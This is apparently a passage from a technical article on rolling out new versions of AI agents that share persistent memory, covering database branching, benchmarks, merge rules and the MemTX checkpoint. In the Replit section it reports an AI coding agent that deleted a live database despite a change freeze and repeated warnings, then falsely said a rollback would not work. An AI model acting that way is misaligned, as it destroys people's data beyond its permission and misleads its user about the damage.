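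Anthropic advises developers to switch their sessions to the output store and then archive or delete the original. Archiving makes a store read-only, excludes it from new sessions and can't be undone. If the team archived the original at 11:05, the older session could presumably no longer save to it, and the team couldn't attach it again at 13:00. The team therefore has to keep the original available until its last session has ended and they no longer expect to switch back to it.

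The same problem affects the agent's code and prompts. Van Dongen and Guardiani (2026) point out in *Updating AI Agents safely in production* that an agent waiting for a person's approval can run for weeks, so some sessions will overlap with an upgrade. They write for Restate, whose software handles such upgrades, so they have a commercial interest in the problem.

In their example, a fraud-detection agent calls a tool that rates a payment as highly suspicious, 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Before the agent uses the result, its developers release a version with a scale from 0 to 100. The agent resumes with the saved 8 and the new description of the tool, concludes that 8 out of 100 is nearly harmless, and lets the payment through without triggering an error.

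Van Dongen and Guardiani propose making each release a complete snapshot that never changes, like the numbered agent versions in AWS's product. They would also keep each session on the release it started with and send new sessions to the latest one. Their snapshot doesn't include the memory store, so if releases share a store, a session on an old release could read notes that a newer release wrote. Each session should therefore keep its original store as well.

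Keeping sessions on their original release is a problem when that release is faulty. In the shop, a rollback that only redirects new conversations to the stable version doesn't stop canary sessions that are waiting for a manager to approve a refund. When the approval arrives, those sessions resume on the canary version and can write more notes about the 60-day window.

Restate lets an operator move a running session to another release, or cancel it and start again. Moving it means the stable version has to interpret a history that the canary version produced, and could misread it as in the fraud example. Starting again avoids that risk but repeats the work, and could repeat a payment if the software doesn't detect the duplicate.

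The operator first has to know which sessions are affected. Restate shows how many are still running on each release, so a team can tell when it is safe to remove an old release. A team that switches memory stores needs the same count for each store.

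## Keeping a trial version's writes separate

A team builds a shadow table because it has already decided to switch to that table. During a canary release, the team doesn't yet know whether it will keep what the new version writes, so it needs somewhere to hold those writes in the meantime. Some databases offer branches, which can hold them. *BRANCHBENCH* (Ang, Durand et al., 2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated database state that programs can change independently of its parent and that shares as much unchanged data with the parent as possible.

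### How a branch shares data with its parent

Branching databases use copy-on-write because copying the whole database for every branch would be slow and take a lot of storage. At first, the branch only points to the parent's data. When a program changes something on the branch, the database copies the affected block and changes the copy. If a database has 10,000 blocks and a canary version changes entries in 300 of them, the branch stores its own copies of those 300 and shares the other 9,700 with the parent. Discarding the branch frees the 300 copies and leaves the parent unchanged.

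Products differ in what they copy:

- Xata and TigerData copy blocks of storage, typically 4 to 64 kilobytes each. Changing one short entry can therefore copy a whole block.
- Dolt keeps its data in a tree and copies only the parts of the tree that lead to the changed row.
- Neon records the point in its log where the branch begins, and rebuilds pages of data from the log when a program reads them.

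An ordinary database transaction can also hold changes back and then cancel them, but databases are designed for short transactions. A transaction left open for a four-day trial would stop the database from clearing out old versions of rows, and other programs couldn't join it because it has no name they could use to find it.

Zhang (2026), in *Zeta-Lite*, describes a small database for web browsers, intended partly for agent memory. It keeps every version of every row with the time of the change, so all it needs for a branch is a starting time. A query on the branch returns the main data as it stood at that time, plus the branch's own changes. If the memory table already contains entry 1, a trial could look like this:

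```sql
CREATE BRANCH trial;
SET zeta_branch = 'trial';
INSERT INTO memory VALUES (2, 'refund window is 60 days');
SELECT * FROM memory;   -- returns entries 1 and 2
RESET zeta_branch;
SELECT * FROM memory;   -- returns entry 1 only
DROP BRANCH trial;
```

The last command discards entry 2, while a merge command would add it to the main data. Zhang argues that branches suit agents that want to try a plan and keep the result only if it works. The tests measured the database's speed and reliability but didn't include an agent using it. The preview version can't save a database that has open branches, so closing the browser tab loses the branch, which rules out trials lasting several days.

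### An algorithm for isolating a canary version

The same idea works for a memory store whose entries have names, such as file paths:

1. The team creates an empty branch for the canary version. The stable version keeps using the shared store.
2. When the canary version reads an entry, the software looks in the branch first. It looks in the shared store only if the branch has nothing under that name.
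3. When the canary version adds an entry, the software saves it in the branch. When it edits a shared entry, the software copies the entry to the branch and edits the copy.
4. When the canary version deletes a shared entry, the software puts a deletion mark in the branch under the same name. The entry itself stays in the shared store.
5. If the team promotes the canary version, it applies the branch's entries and deletion marks to the shared store. If it withdraws the canary version, it discards the branch.

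Let *M*(*k*) be the shared store's entry with the name *k*, and *B*(*k*) the branch's. The canary version reads

- *B*(*k*) if the branch has an entry named *k*
- nothing if the branch has a deletion mark for *k*
- *M*(*k*) otherwise

The stable version always reads *M*(*k*). For one customer of the shop, the result might look like this:

| Entry | Shared store | Branch | Canary version reads | Stable version reads |
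|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe size | 39 | | 39 | 39 |
| Preferred contact | Email | Phone | Phone | Email |
| Delivery note | Leave with neighbour | Deletion mark | Nothing | Leave with neighbour |
| Refund window | | 60 days | 60 days | Nothing |

Software for agents already uses this layout for ordinary files. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* describes a file system that shows an agent a merged view of two layers: a read-only layer with the original files and a writable layer with the agent's changes.

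In the algorithm, the canary version reads the current shared store, so a new shop policy reaches both agent versions. However, if the stable version updates an entry that the canary version has already copied, the canary version keeps reading its own older copy. A branch in Zeta-Lite instead reads the main data as it was when the branch began. This avoids mixing current and older data, but by the end of the trial the canary version would be working with shared data that is four days old. Zeta-Lite has a command that moves the branch's starting point forward.

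Most agents search their memory by meaning, which complicates step 2. The software has to search both stores, remove any shared entry that the branch has replaced or marked as deleted, and then rank what remains. If it fetches the five closest shared entries and the branch has replaced three of them, it has to fetch more. This removal works only if the canary version edits the old entry. If the canary version instead saves "wears size 40" as a new entry, that entry has a different name from the shared "wears size 39", so the model may receive both.

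### Two memory stores in place of a branch

Anthropic doesn't document a way to branch a memory store, but a team can approximate a branch with two stores. The canary version's sessions get read-only access to the main store and can write to a second store, which starts empty. The stable version's sessions get only the main store. Anthropic suggests pairing a read-only store with a writable one when a store has outgrown its original purpose.

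The file system enforces the read-only setting, so any attempt by the model to write to the main store fails. The team has to choose this setting explicitly, because stores are writable by default. The team can discard the trial's memory by no longer attaching the second store. Deleting that store also deletes its version history, so it is safer to keep the store until the team is sure it needs nothing from it.

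The main thing missing is a rule for which store takes precedence when they disagree. The documentation doesn't give one, and each store appears to the agent as a separate folder. The team can attach up to 4,096 characters of instructions to each store, and could tell the agent to prefer the second. A similar instruction did little in the tests by Shen and colleagues, but their agents couldn't see which policy was the old one. Here the agent could tell from the folder, so the instruction might work better.

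The canary version also can't correct or delete anything in the main store. If a customer says the address saved there is wrong, the agent can only save the new address in the second store, possibly with a note to ignore the old one. The note acts as a deletion mark, but no software enforces it. To implement the full algorithm, a team would have to put its own software between the agent and the two stores.

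A store can also fill up, because it holds at most 2,000 documents and attempts to save more fail. If the shop's canary version saved its 1,500 entries a day as separate documents in one trial store shared by all customers, the store would be full a third of the way through the trial. Giving each customer a main store and a trial store avoids this, and it fits Anthropic's recommendation to use small stores, such as one per user.

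### Fast branches or fast reads

Ang and colleagues built a benchmark, BranchBench, to test whether databases can support agents that create many branches. Its five workloads imitate different jobs an agent might do. In each step, a program creates a branch, changes its data or structure, runs queries to judge the result, and sometimes deletes the branch. The researchers tested Neon, Dolt, Xata, TigerData and two methods built into PostgreSQL, and stopped each workload after two hours.

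| Workload | Steps | Neon finished | Dolt finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development: change the schema and run tests | 100 | 25 | All |
| Failure reproduction: replay past changes to find the one that caused an error | 10 | All | All |
| Data cleaning: try different repairs and compare them | 200 | 26 | All |
| Tree search: explore sequences of decisions up to 25 levels deep | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
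| Simulation: play out 1,000 possible futures | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

No system finished all five. The two PostgreSQL methods finished only failure reproduction and simulation, in which the program deletes each branch as soon as it has judged the result. TigerData finished only failure reproduction. Xata finished none, partly because the company cut off the researchers' access during the tests.

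Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. As branches and changes accumulated, though, Dolt's reads took 5 to 4,000 times as long as Neon's. Neon starts a separate process with its own resources for each branch, which takes time but keeps reads fast. Its cloud service allows only 20 live branches at once, which is why Neon left so many steps unfinished. Dolt runs all branches in one process, so creating a branch is almost instant, but the branches compete for the same processor and disk.

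The comparison is somewhat unfair to Neon because the researchers used its hosted service over a network but ran Dolt on a machine they rented. Network delays account for part of Neon's slow branching and help explain why Dolt was faster at looking up single rows, even though it was much slower at reading ranges of rows.

BranchBench measures one agent exploring one task, with no other users on the database. A canary release needs a single branch that lasts for days and serves thousands of customers. It hardly matters if that branch takes a minute to create, and the limit of 20 live branches matters only if the team gives each customer a separate one. Read speed matters more. When the researchers read from one branch at a time, adding other branches slowed neither system. When they read from many branches at once, Dolt's total read speed stopped rising at four branches, but one canary version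 and one stable version need only two. These results are encouraging for canary releases, but the benchmark doesn't include the searches by meaning that agents use to find memories.

BranchBench also shows that discarding a branch doesn't always erase it. Neon frees the space, while Dolt keeps the history of deleted branches. That history could help a team that discards a branch too soon, but it could be a problem if a customer asks the shop to delete her data.

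Agents seem to use branches much more than people do. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents on Neon created 20 times as many branches as people and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. The paper doesn't specify the period or whether the figures are totals or averages per user. If they are totals, they may partly reflect how many agents there are, since agents now create most of Neon's databases. Their share rose from 0.1% to 80%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Databricks, which owns Neon and sells tools for building agents, puts the agents' share of testing and development environments at 97% in its *State of AI Agents* (2026).

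If the two ratios use the same basis, agents perform 2.5 times (50/20) as many rollbacks per branch as people do. Most of these rollbacks presumably discard experiments, like those in BranchBench, rather than withdraw releases.

### How Replit separated its databases

Replit's AI agent builds apps from users' descriptions. In July 2025, the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies from a live database, as Fortune (2025) reported. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, who had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself.

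According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production at the time. SaaStr calls this the biggest problem and admits that its team had never imagined it. SaaStr also says the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate the databases automatically.

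Every app now has a development database and a production database, and the agent can change only the development one. According to Replit, the agent can usually read production data through a replica, a read-only copy that the system keeps up to date. When the user publishes a new version, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to production, but normally not the data. It warns about changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy of production, and waits for the user's approval.

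This resembles the arrangement with two memory stores, in which the agent can read live data but writes somewhere else. In both cases, an access setting stops the agent from changing live data, which instructions failed to do for Lemkin.

In Replit's older system, a team could share a database by accident when copying an app, because the copy kept the original's database address. Both apps, including their published versions, then used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026. A team that creates a canary version by copying the stable version's configuration could also copy the memory store's address by mistake, and both versions would then write to the same store.

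The comparison with canary releases fails because the data differ in value. A development database typically contains test accounts and sample records, and Replit advises users to copy such data to production only if it is safe to use there. A canary version serves real customers, and much of the data it saves is worth keeping.

### What the shop loses by discarding the branch

In the shop with the 30-day refund window, the canary version's branch contains 6,000 entries after four days. Discarding the branch removes the 200 false entries about a 60-day window. It also removes 5,800 sound entries, of which 4,000 record things that users said and 1,800 are correct inferences.

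Suppose a customer told the canary version on Tuesday that she had moved. After the team discards the branch on Thursday, the stable version finds her old address in the shared store and sends her boots there. The canary version had recorded the move correctly, so the rollback caused the error. But restoring the whole store to its state before the trial would lose much more, because it would also erase the stable version's 114,000 entries.

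If the team has kept the 2,000 conversations that the canary version handled, the stable version can read them and write its own notes. It would have to do this before customers return, and it would also read the canary version's claims about the 60 days.

### Sharing what users said and isolating inferences

The team could instead sort the entries as the canary version writes them. Things that users said go to the shared store, where both versions can read them immediately, and only inferences go to the branch. If the sorting were perfect, the three arrangements would compare as follows after the team withdraws the canary version:

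| Arrangement | False entries that remain | Sound inferences lost | User statements lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary version writes everything to the shared store | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Canary version writes everything to a branch | 0 | 1,800 | 4,000 |
| Canary version writes only inferences to a branch | 0 | 1,800 | 0 |

The sorting won't be perfect, because a language model writes the entries in its own words. If a customer says "I might send these back", the agent may save "Customer is returning the boots". The entry looks like a report of what she said, but the agent has turned a possibility into a decision. Other entries combine the two kinds, such as the earlier example "Customer plans to return the boots within the 60-day window". The software would have to split that sentence to share the first half and isolate the second.

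A customer's statement can also depend on something the canary version told her. Suppose it tells her she has 60 days to return the boots, and she replies, "Then I'll try them on holiday and send them back in six weeks." An entry saying she plans to return them in six weeks accurately records her words, so it goes to the shared store. After the rollback, the stable version may read it and plan for a return after the real 30-day window has closed. The entry doesn't mention 60 days, so searching for that figure won't find it.

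If the canary version labels its own entries, the team is relying on the version it is testing to sort them correctly. Suppose it mislabels 5% of its 2,000 inferences as user statements. Then 100 inferences would reach the shared store, including about 10 of the 200 false ones if it mislabels those at the same rate. A fault in how the agent distinguishes its own conclusions from the user's words could let through many more.

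Databases can enforce this kind of rule. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares tax returns and may record an expense only if it comes from a real receipt. The database can check this by tracing which rows went into each result. In the paper's tests on five database systems, such checks added almost no delay. For the shop, the rule would be that every entry in the shared store must come only from a user's message.

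But a sentence written by a language model carries no such trace. Any part of the conversation, including the model's own earlier replies and inferences, could have influenced it. *Agentic Data Environments* lists carrying labels through summarising as an unsolved problem. Using another model as a checker is not a reliable substitute. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since replaced by newer models, whether database queries broke a simple rule, their F1 score was only 0.4. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed violations and false alarms. Checking memory entries is a different task, and newer models may do better.

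A simpler option is to sort text by who wrote it. The software copies each user message into the shared store unchanged and puts everything the agent writes in the branch. This needs no judgement, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues found in their puzzle tests that raw records were more useful than consolidated ones. However, the stable version has to search through long, unselected messages, some of which make no sense alone. "Yes, please" means nothing without the agent's question, and adding the question puts the canary version's words back in the shared store. The plan to return the boots in six weeks would also end up there.

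The choice may depend on the kind of fact. Addresses, shoe sizes and delivery preferences rarely depend on what the agent said, and a form with fixed fields can record them without free text. A team could share those facts and keep everything else in the branch. A rollback would then lose some of what customers said, but probably not what they would be most annoyed to repeat.

### When the canary version affects the stable version's customers

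A canary release compares customers on the canary version with customers on the stable version. The comparison works only if customers on the stable version have the same experience they would have had without the trial. This condition may fail if the canary version can write to any store that the stable version can read, a problem statisticians call interference.

Suppose that with separate memories, the stable version would get 1% of refund questions wrong and the canary version 9%, a difference of 8 percentage points. If reading some of the canary version's notes raises the stable version's error rate to 3%, the measured difference shrinks to 6 points. The canary version looks less harmful because it has made the stable version worse. The measured difference can also understate the benefit of a good canary version, because its better notes improve the stable version too.

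The canary version also reads notes written by the stable version. While both versions serve the same customers, these are most of the notes it reads, because it writes only 5% of new entries itself. After promotion, it would write all new entries. A fault that grows as an agent reads and builds on its own notes could therefore stay small during the trial and appear only when every customer is exposed to it.

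Many of these problems arise when the team assigns conversations to the two versions at random. If 5% of conversations go to the canary version, a customer who has four conversations has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of reaching it at least once. A fault in the canary's notes could then affect about 19% of these customers, even though that version handles only 5% of conversations.

Isolating the canary version's writes doesn't fix this and creates another problem. If a customer gives her new address to the canary version on Tuesday and reaches the stable version on Friday, the stable version won't have the address. It will seem as if it has lost the address, which will make it look worse in the comparison.

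Assigning each customer to one version for the whole trial avoids both problems. The software can use each customer's account number to compute a number from 0 to 99, then send customers with 0 to 4 to the canary version. All new notes about a customer then come from the same version, so the trial also gives a better idea of what would happen after promotion, though it still begins with the stable version's older notes.

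If several people share a memory store, the team has to assign them all to the same version. For example, when a business sells its software to other companies, known as tenants, all of a tenant's employees may use one store. If one employee used the canary version and a colleague used the stable version, each version would read the other's notes. Some stores serve everyone, such as one with general lessons about the shop's policies. The canary version should be able to read these stores but not write to them.

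A separate memory store doesn't completely isolate the canary version, because the two versions may share other systems. *Agentic Data Environments* describes the same problem when a developer branches an agent's program but not its database, so experimental changes leak out through the shared database. In the shop, if the canary version reserves replacement boots for returns it shouldn't have accepted, the stable version's customers may find their size out of stock.

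Assigning larger groups makes the trial less precise. Conversations with the same customer or tenant tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. If *n* conversations come from groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group, they are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent conversations. Suppose *ρ* is 0.2. The canary version's 2,000 conversations are worth about 1,250 if they come from 500 customers with four each. If they come from 10 tenants with 200 each, they are worth only about 49. With so few, the team could easily miss a fault that affects one conversation in ten, like the canary version's wrong refund window. More conversations with the same 10 tenants would hardly help, since with this correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 50. The team would need to include more tenants, which exposes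 more people to the canary version.

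## Checking and merging the trial version's writes

When a team promotes a canary version, the entries in its branch move into the shared store, where they are available to every later conversation. The team should check the entries before they move, and it needs a rule for combining them with what the stable version has written in the meantime.

### Write, audit, publish

Data engineers have a routine for this called write-audit-publish. According to Moffatt, in *Data Engineering Patterns*, Netflix popularised it in 2017 through a conference talk by Michelle Winters. Apache Iceberg, an open-source format for very large tables, supports the routine with branches:

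1. An engineer creates an audit branch from a version of the table and sets how long to keep it, seven days in Iceberg's example.
2. A program writes new rows to the branch. Everyone else keeps reading the main table.
3. A second program checks the data in the branch.
4. If the data passes, one command makes the main table point to the branch's latest version. Iceberg calls this a fast-forward.

Readers see either all the new rows or none of them. According to AWS, the company Tubular Labs checks each batch against its complete dataset before publishing it this way.

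Bauplan, a data company, applies the routine to tables that AI agents change. Its users run pipelines, in which each program builds a new table from earlier ones. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Montana and colleagues, 2026) explains that every run gets its own temporary branch. The software writes all the run's tables there, tests them, and merges the branch only if nothing failed. If a run breaks after updating the first of three tables, the main data still has the previous version of all three.

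The failed branch stays available so that people can find out what went wrong, but an agent could start a new branch from it, do its own work there and merge the result, which would bring the unfinished table into the main data. The researchers found this problem using Alloy, a program that searches a design for sequences of events that break its rules. Hiding failed branches would prevent it, but would also stop anyone from reusing the parts that worked. A team could make the same mistake with agent memory by withdrawing one canary version and starting the next one from its branch.

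Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, had agents repair a pipeline that two incompatible code libraries had broken. The owner of the data writes a verifier, a function that examines a branch and returns true or false, and the software merges the agent's branch only if the verifier returns true. Some models failed to repair the pipeline, but their attempts did not damage the live data. This was a demonstration with one kind of fault, not a systematic test. *Skill Issues* (2026), a later paper on the same software, adds that each command corresponds to a definite change in the data, so a program can check the changes more easily.

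A verifier can only test for errors its author thought of. The shop could reject any entry that gives a refund window other than 30 days, but only if it suspected that error in advance. All-or-nothing publishing also suits a batch of sales figures better than a memory store. If one false entry fails the check, the shop can't publish any of the canary version's 6,000 entries, although 5,800 are sound.

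### How a three-way merge works

A fast-forward is possible only if the main data hasn't changed since the branch began. During the shop's four-day trial, the stable version adds 114,000 entries to the shared store. Replacing the store with the canary version's branch would drop those entries, so the team has to merge the two.

A three-way merge compares three versions of each record. Let *O*(*k*) be the record with the key *k* when the branch began, *M*(*k*) the record in the main data now, and *B*(*k*) the record in the branch now. The merged record is

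- *M*(*k*) if *B*(*k*) = *O*(*k*), because the branch didn't change it
- *B*(*k*) if *M*(*k*) = *O*(*k*), because the main data didn't change it
- either one if *M*(*k*) = *B*(*k*), because both made the same change
- a conflict otherwise, which someone has to resolve

Merging requires the original version because the two current ones don't show where each change was made. If the branch has a phone number for a customer and the main data doesn't, either the branch added it or the main data deleted it. The merge should keep the number in the first case and remove it in the second.

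This works well for database rows because the key identifies the records to compare, and each column holds one kind of fact. Two changes to a customer's shoe size are therefore changes to the same column of the same row. Zhang tested a related rule for simultaneous transactions in Zeta-Lite. In each of 5,000 rounds, two transactions tried to change the same row, and the database accepted one and rejected the other. When eight transactions at a time wrote to different rows, it accepted all 40,000.

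Changes to different rows can still be incompatible. If the main data and the branch each gain a new default address for the same customer, a merge accepts both rows and the customer has two defaults. Engineers can prevent this with a constraint, a database rule that allows only one default per customer, but free-text memory has no comparable rules.

### A clean merge that leaves a contradiction

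Suppose the shop assigns conversations to the two versions at random. Before the trial, the memory store records that a customer works at an office on weekdays and wants her parcels delivered to her home in the evening. On Tuesday she tells the canary version that she now works from home, and it updates the entry about where she works in its branch. On Wednesday she asks the stable version for daytime deliveries. The stable version can't see Tuesday's change, so it infers that her parcels should go to the office.

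| Entry | Before the trial | Canary version | Stable version | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday workplace | Office | **Home** | Office | Home |
| Deliveries | Home, evenings | Home, evenings | **Office, daytime** | Office, daytime |

Each version's memory makes sense by itself, and no entry changed in both, so the merge reports no conflict. But under the merged memory, her parcels go to an office where she no longer works.

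The merge can also report a conflict where the two versions have only worded the same fact differently.

Assigning each customer to one version would prevent the mistake with the parcels, but not contradictions with entries that apply to everyone. The shop's policy entry lists a 30-day refund window, while the canary version's note about this customer's boots lists 60 days. The two entries have different names, so a three-way merge never compares them.

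### Finding conflicts by meaning

*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find contradictions when someone adds new text to an AI system's memory. In one example, an AI investment adviser's memory says that a student likes Warren Buffett's strategies, and the student then buys cryptocurrency. The software flagged the older entry because Buffett avoids cryptocurrencies. The two entries share no key and hardly any words, and finding the tension between them requires knowing Buffett's view of cryptocurrency, which neither entry mentions. They also may not conflict, since the student could admire Buffett but disagree with him about cryptocurrency.

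The software works in three steps:

1. It picks out the people, things and ideas in each entry and links them in a graph.
2. When new text arrives, it ranks the existing entries by how strongly the graph connects them to that text, and selects the most relevant.
3. A language model labels each selected entry as conflicting, ambiguous or compatible.

The researchers tested this on four lists of 30 to 65 entries: two game designs, the adviser's memory and a set of rules for a coding assistant. They prepared 78 changes, each of which typically conflicted with two to four existing entries. For comparison, they also gave a model the whole list and asked it to label every entry. The three-step method found 1.6 times as large a share of the real conflicts as this did, but its warnings were less likely to be correct, by the same factor. The two methods had about the same F1 score, which combines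 both measures. When the researchers instead asked the model to write the edits directly, it found less than half as many conflicts as the three-step method.

Vaithilingam and colleagues accepted the extra false alarms because people in their pilot studies considered a missed conflict catastrophic and a false alarm easy to dismiss. That preference suits a short list with an attentive owner. In the shop, comparing each of the canary version's 6,000 entries with each of the stable version's 114,000 would take 684 million comparisons, so the check has to select likely candidates first. The tests don't show how well this selection works on a store of that size.

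In the main study, 12 people each updated two lists of 30 entries, one with the researchers' software and one with Canvas, the document editor in ChatGPT. Half of them always looked at the flagged conflicts before changing anything. In 18 cases, Canvas failed to find any conflicts, and in nine of those the participant accepted its result without further checks. The researchers' software encouraged more careful editing, but five people skipped parts of the list that it hadn't flagged. A conflict that the software misses may therefore get less attention than it would from someone working without help.

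At one minute per entry, one member of the shop's staff would need 100 hours to review the canary version's 6,000 entries, so most of the checking would have to be automatic.

### A checkpoint that most memory systems lack

Ding and colleagues propose a lifecycle for agent memory in which a new entry first goes into quarantine. Agents can use it only after a check that its source is trustworthy and that whatever permitted the entry still applies. They call this step "the missing gate". Of the 435 works in their survey, 200 deal with writing memory, 269 with retrieving it and 87 with validating it. Most of those 87 filter entries when an agent searches for them, and few have a separate check before an entry joins the live memory. In an ordinary vector store, an entry is live as soon as the agent saves it.

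Li, Wang and colleagues built such a checkpoint in *MemTX* (2026). Their software sits between agents and a shared memory store. Each entry has a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "order 841", "refund status" and "eligible". It also records the source and its level of authority, the writer's confidence, when the entry is valid, who may read it, and which earlier entries it came from.

To write, an agent opens a transaction, and the software takes a snapshot of the entries visible at that moment. New entries are tentative, and under the normal settings other agents can't see them. When the agent asks to commit them, each entry goes through four checks:

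1. **Evidence.** The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source's authority is at least 0.9. User messages and highly trusted tools have that much authority.
2. **Validity.** The current time must fall within the period for which the entry is valid.
3. **Conflict.** The software looks for a committed entry with the same subject and attribute but a different value. If that entry arrived after the snapshot, the new one is out of date and fails. Otherwise, the source with more authority wins. If two sources have equal authority, the new entry waits for a user to review it. This check also stops an agent from copying private information into an entry that more people can read.
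4. **Dependencies.** The entry fails if anything it came from, directly or indirectly, is awaiting revocation.

Entries that fail go into quarantine with a reason attached, and the software can check them again later. The rest can still go ahead, whereas in write-audit-publish one bad entry would hold them all back.

Whether this would stop the shop's false entries depends on how the canary version stores them. If it saves "60 days" as the shop's refund window, the third check finds the official policy, which has more authority, and rejects the new value. If it saves the figure as a fact about one customer's boots, the check has nothing to compare it with, and the entry would probably pass all four checks if its stated confidence is 0.6 or more. The conflict check matches entries by key, as a three-way merge does, so it also misses contradictions between entries with different keys.

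### Holding back actions and repairing what follows

MemTX also blocks tools it treats as irreversible, such as refunds and outgoing emails, while any tentative entry from outside the transaction's snapshot is pending, including the agent's own. For example, an agent that has just noted that order 841 qualifies for a refund can't issue the refund until the note commits or the agent withdraws it.

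Transactions at the highest risk level must also have at least one entry in their snapshot that has reached a further state, "action-safe". An entry can reach this state only by passing the checks in a transaction at that level. But the entry can be about anything, so its presence doesn't ensure that the facts behind this refund are sound.

If someone later revokes a committed entry, the software follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It revokes the conclusions and quarantines the summaries and profiles until someone rebuilds them from the remaining sources. For each action an agent took as a result, it records whether the action needs compensation or had an irreversible effect.

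This kind of repair could find notes that version tags miss, such as the stable version's note that it had promised a customer she could return her boots until 12 March. The software would find that note through a recorded link between it and the false entry behind the promise.

Li and colleagues acknowledge three limits. The software can't repair a derived entry if nobody recorded its link to the source entry. It logs that an action needs compensation but doesn't carry out the compensation. It also treats each tool as either always or never reversible, although a refund may be reversible only until the payment settles.

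### How MemTX performed

The researchers wrote 90 test cases covering six kinds of fault, such as false tool results, outdated writes that arrive late, and summaries that outlive their sources. Sixty were traps and 30 were legitimate tasks, so a system that blocked everything would score badly. A second set of 56 cases, with 40 traps and 16 legitimate tasks, combined several faults. Fixed rules, not a language model, decided whether each case succeeded.

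They compared MemTX with eight alternatives. Five were their own versions of published systems, and the other three added one MemTX feature each to one of those. Each method ran with five language models:

| Model | 90 cases: MemTX | 90 cases: best alternative | 56 cases: MemTX | 56 cases: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
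| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five models, the difference on the 90 cases was too small to be meaningful. In a separate test of 24 refund situations, agents using MemTX never took an irreversible action based on a wrong value. Agents using the alternatives did so in 12.5% to 50% of situations, depending on the method and model.

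These scores favour MemTX by design. Li and colleagues built both sets of cases themselves because no existing test covered such faults. They wrote each type of compound fault so that stopping it requires a particular part of MemTX, and a system without that part is bound to fail. The results show that the parts work as intended, but not how often such faults occur in real use or how MemTX handles faults that its designers didn't anticipate.

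The researchers also removed parts of MemTX one at a time. On the 90 cases, success fell by about 11 percentage points when they removed either the judgement of conflicting values, the rule on private information, or the repair of derived entries. Removing the block on irreversible actions did not change success on those cases, but in the 56 cases, without it, MemTX let through every trap in which an agent acts after an outdated write.

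Removing the evidence, validity or dependency check changed the result of at most one case. Results were the same at every authority threshold tested and at any confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.6, but confidence thresholds above 0.6 began to block legitimate work. Of the four checks, only the conflict check had a clear benefit in these tests, though the others may still be useful in situations that the cases don't include.

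A separate program examined 5.5 million possible states of the software, with up to four entries and three simultaneous transactions. It found no state in which an irreversible action got past the block or a repair missed a recorded link. Along the way, it exposed a bug that made the repair incomplete when an agent abandoned a transaction.

Two kinds of fault defeated every method:

- An agent read private information, retold it in a shared summary and didn't declare where it came from. Without a declared link, the software had nothing to check. Every method failed these cases with every model.
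- The software rejected an outdated write, and the agent tried again in a new transaction. The new snapshot already included the newer value, so the old one no longer counted as late, and the software decided by authority instead. With three of the five models, no method stopped the outdated value in these cases.

The second fault is a particular concern for a canary release because agents normally retry after an error. A team could make the software remember rejected values across transactions, but an agent might then retry in different words.

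The main tests with language models didn't use the stricter condition for high-risk transactions. When the researchers applied it to every transaction in a store with no action-safe entries yet, MemTX failed 13 to 17 more of the 56 cases. Turning this condition on in an existing memory store will probably block legitimate work until enough entries have passed the checks.

### Faults that outlast the trial

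A canary trial can reveal problems that no check anticipated, but only if an agent reads the faulty entry before the trial ends. How often that happens depends on how soon customers come back.

Suppose each entry has a 2% chance per day of being relevant to a conversation, starting the day after the agent writes it. The chance that an agent has read it at least once after *d* days is 1 − 0.98^*d*. The shop's canary version writes its 200 false entries evenly over four days, 50 a day:

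| Day written | Days left in the trial | Chance of a read | Expected number read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.9% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Agents read about 6 of the 200 entries during the trial. If the team then promotes the canary version, agents read about 88 more for the first time over the next 30 days, leaving 106 unread. At this rate, an entry has a 50% chance of being read within 35 days and a 90% chance within 114 days, and few teams would run a trial that long.

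The team may need to see only one false entry to discover the fault. With 200 false entries, agents will almost certainly read at least one during the trial, but if a rarer fault produces only one a day, there is an 89% chance that they read none.

Reading a false entry may not cause a visible error either. Suppose a customer buys boots on the first day of the trial and asks on the third day whether she can return them. The answer is yes whether the refund window is 30 days or 60. The false entry makes the agent answer wrongly only after day 30, nearly four weeks after the trial has ended. The team could look for such delayed errors by asking the agent test questions with the date set to 45 days after the purchase, but it would have to guess that timing matters.

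By the time anyone notices a false entry, other entries may depend on it. Ding and colleagues discuss DeepScientist, a research agent that promotes its findings after stricter tests and uses them to choose later experiments. If a promoted finding turns out to be wrong, the agent may already have used it to choose dozens of experiments. Ding and colleagues found no test of whether the system can recover from such an error.

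The shop therefore needs to keep each entry's version tag and its links to other entries long after promotion. A seven-day limit like the one in Iceberg's example would delete the separate record of the trial more than three weeks before the first wrong refund on boots bought that week.

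## Restoring earlier memory after a fault is found late

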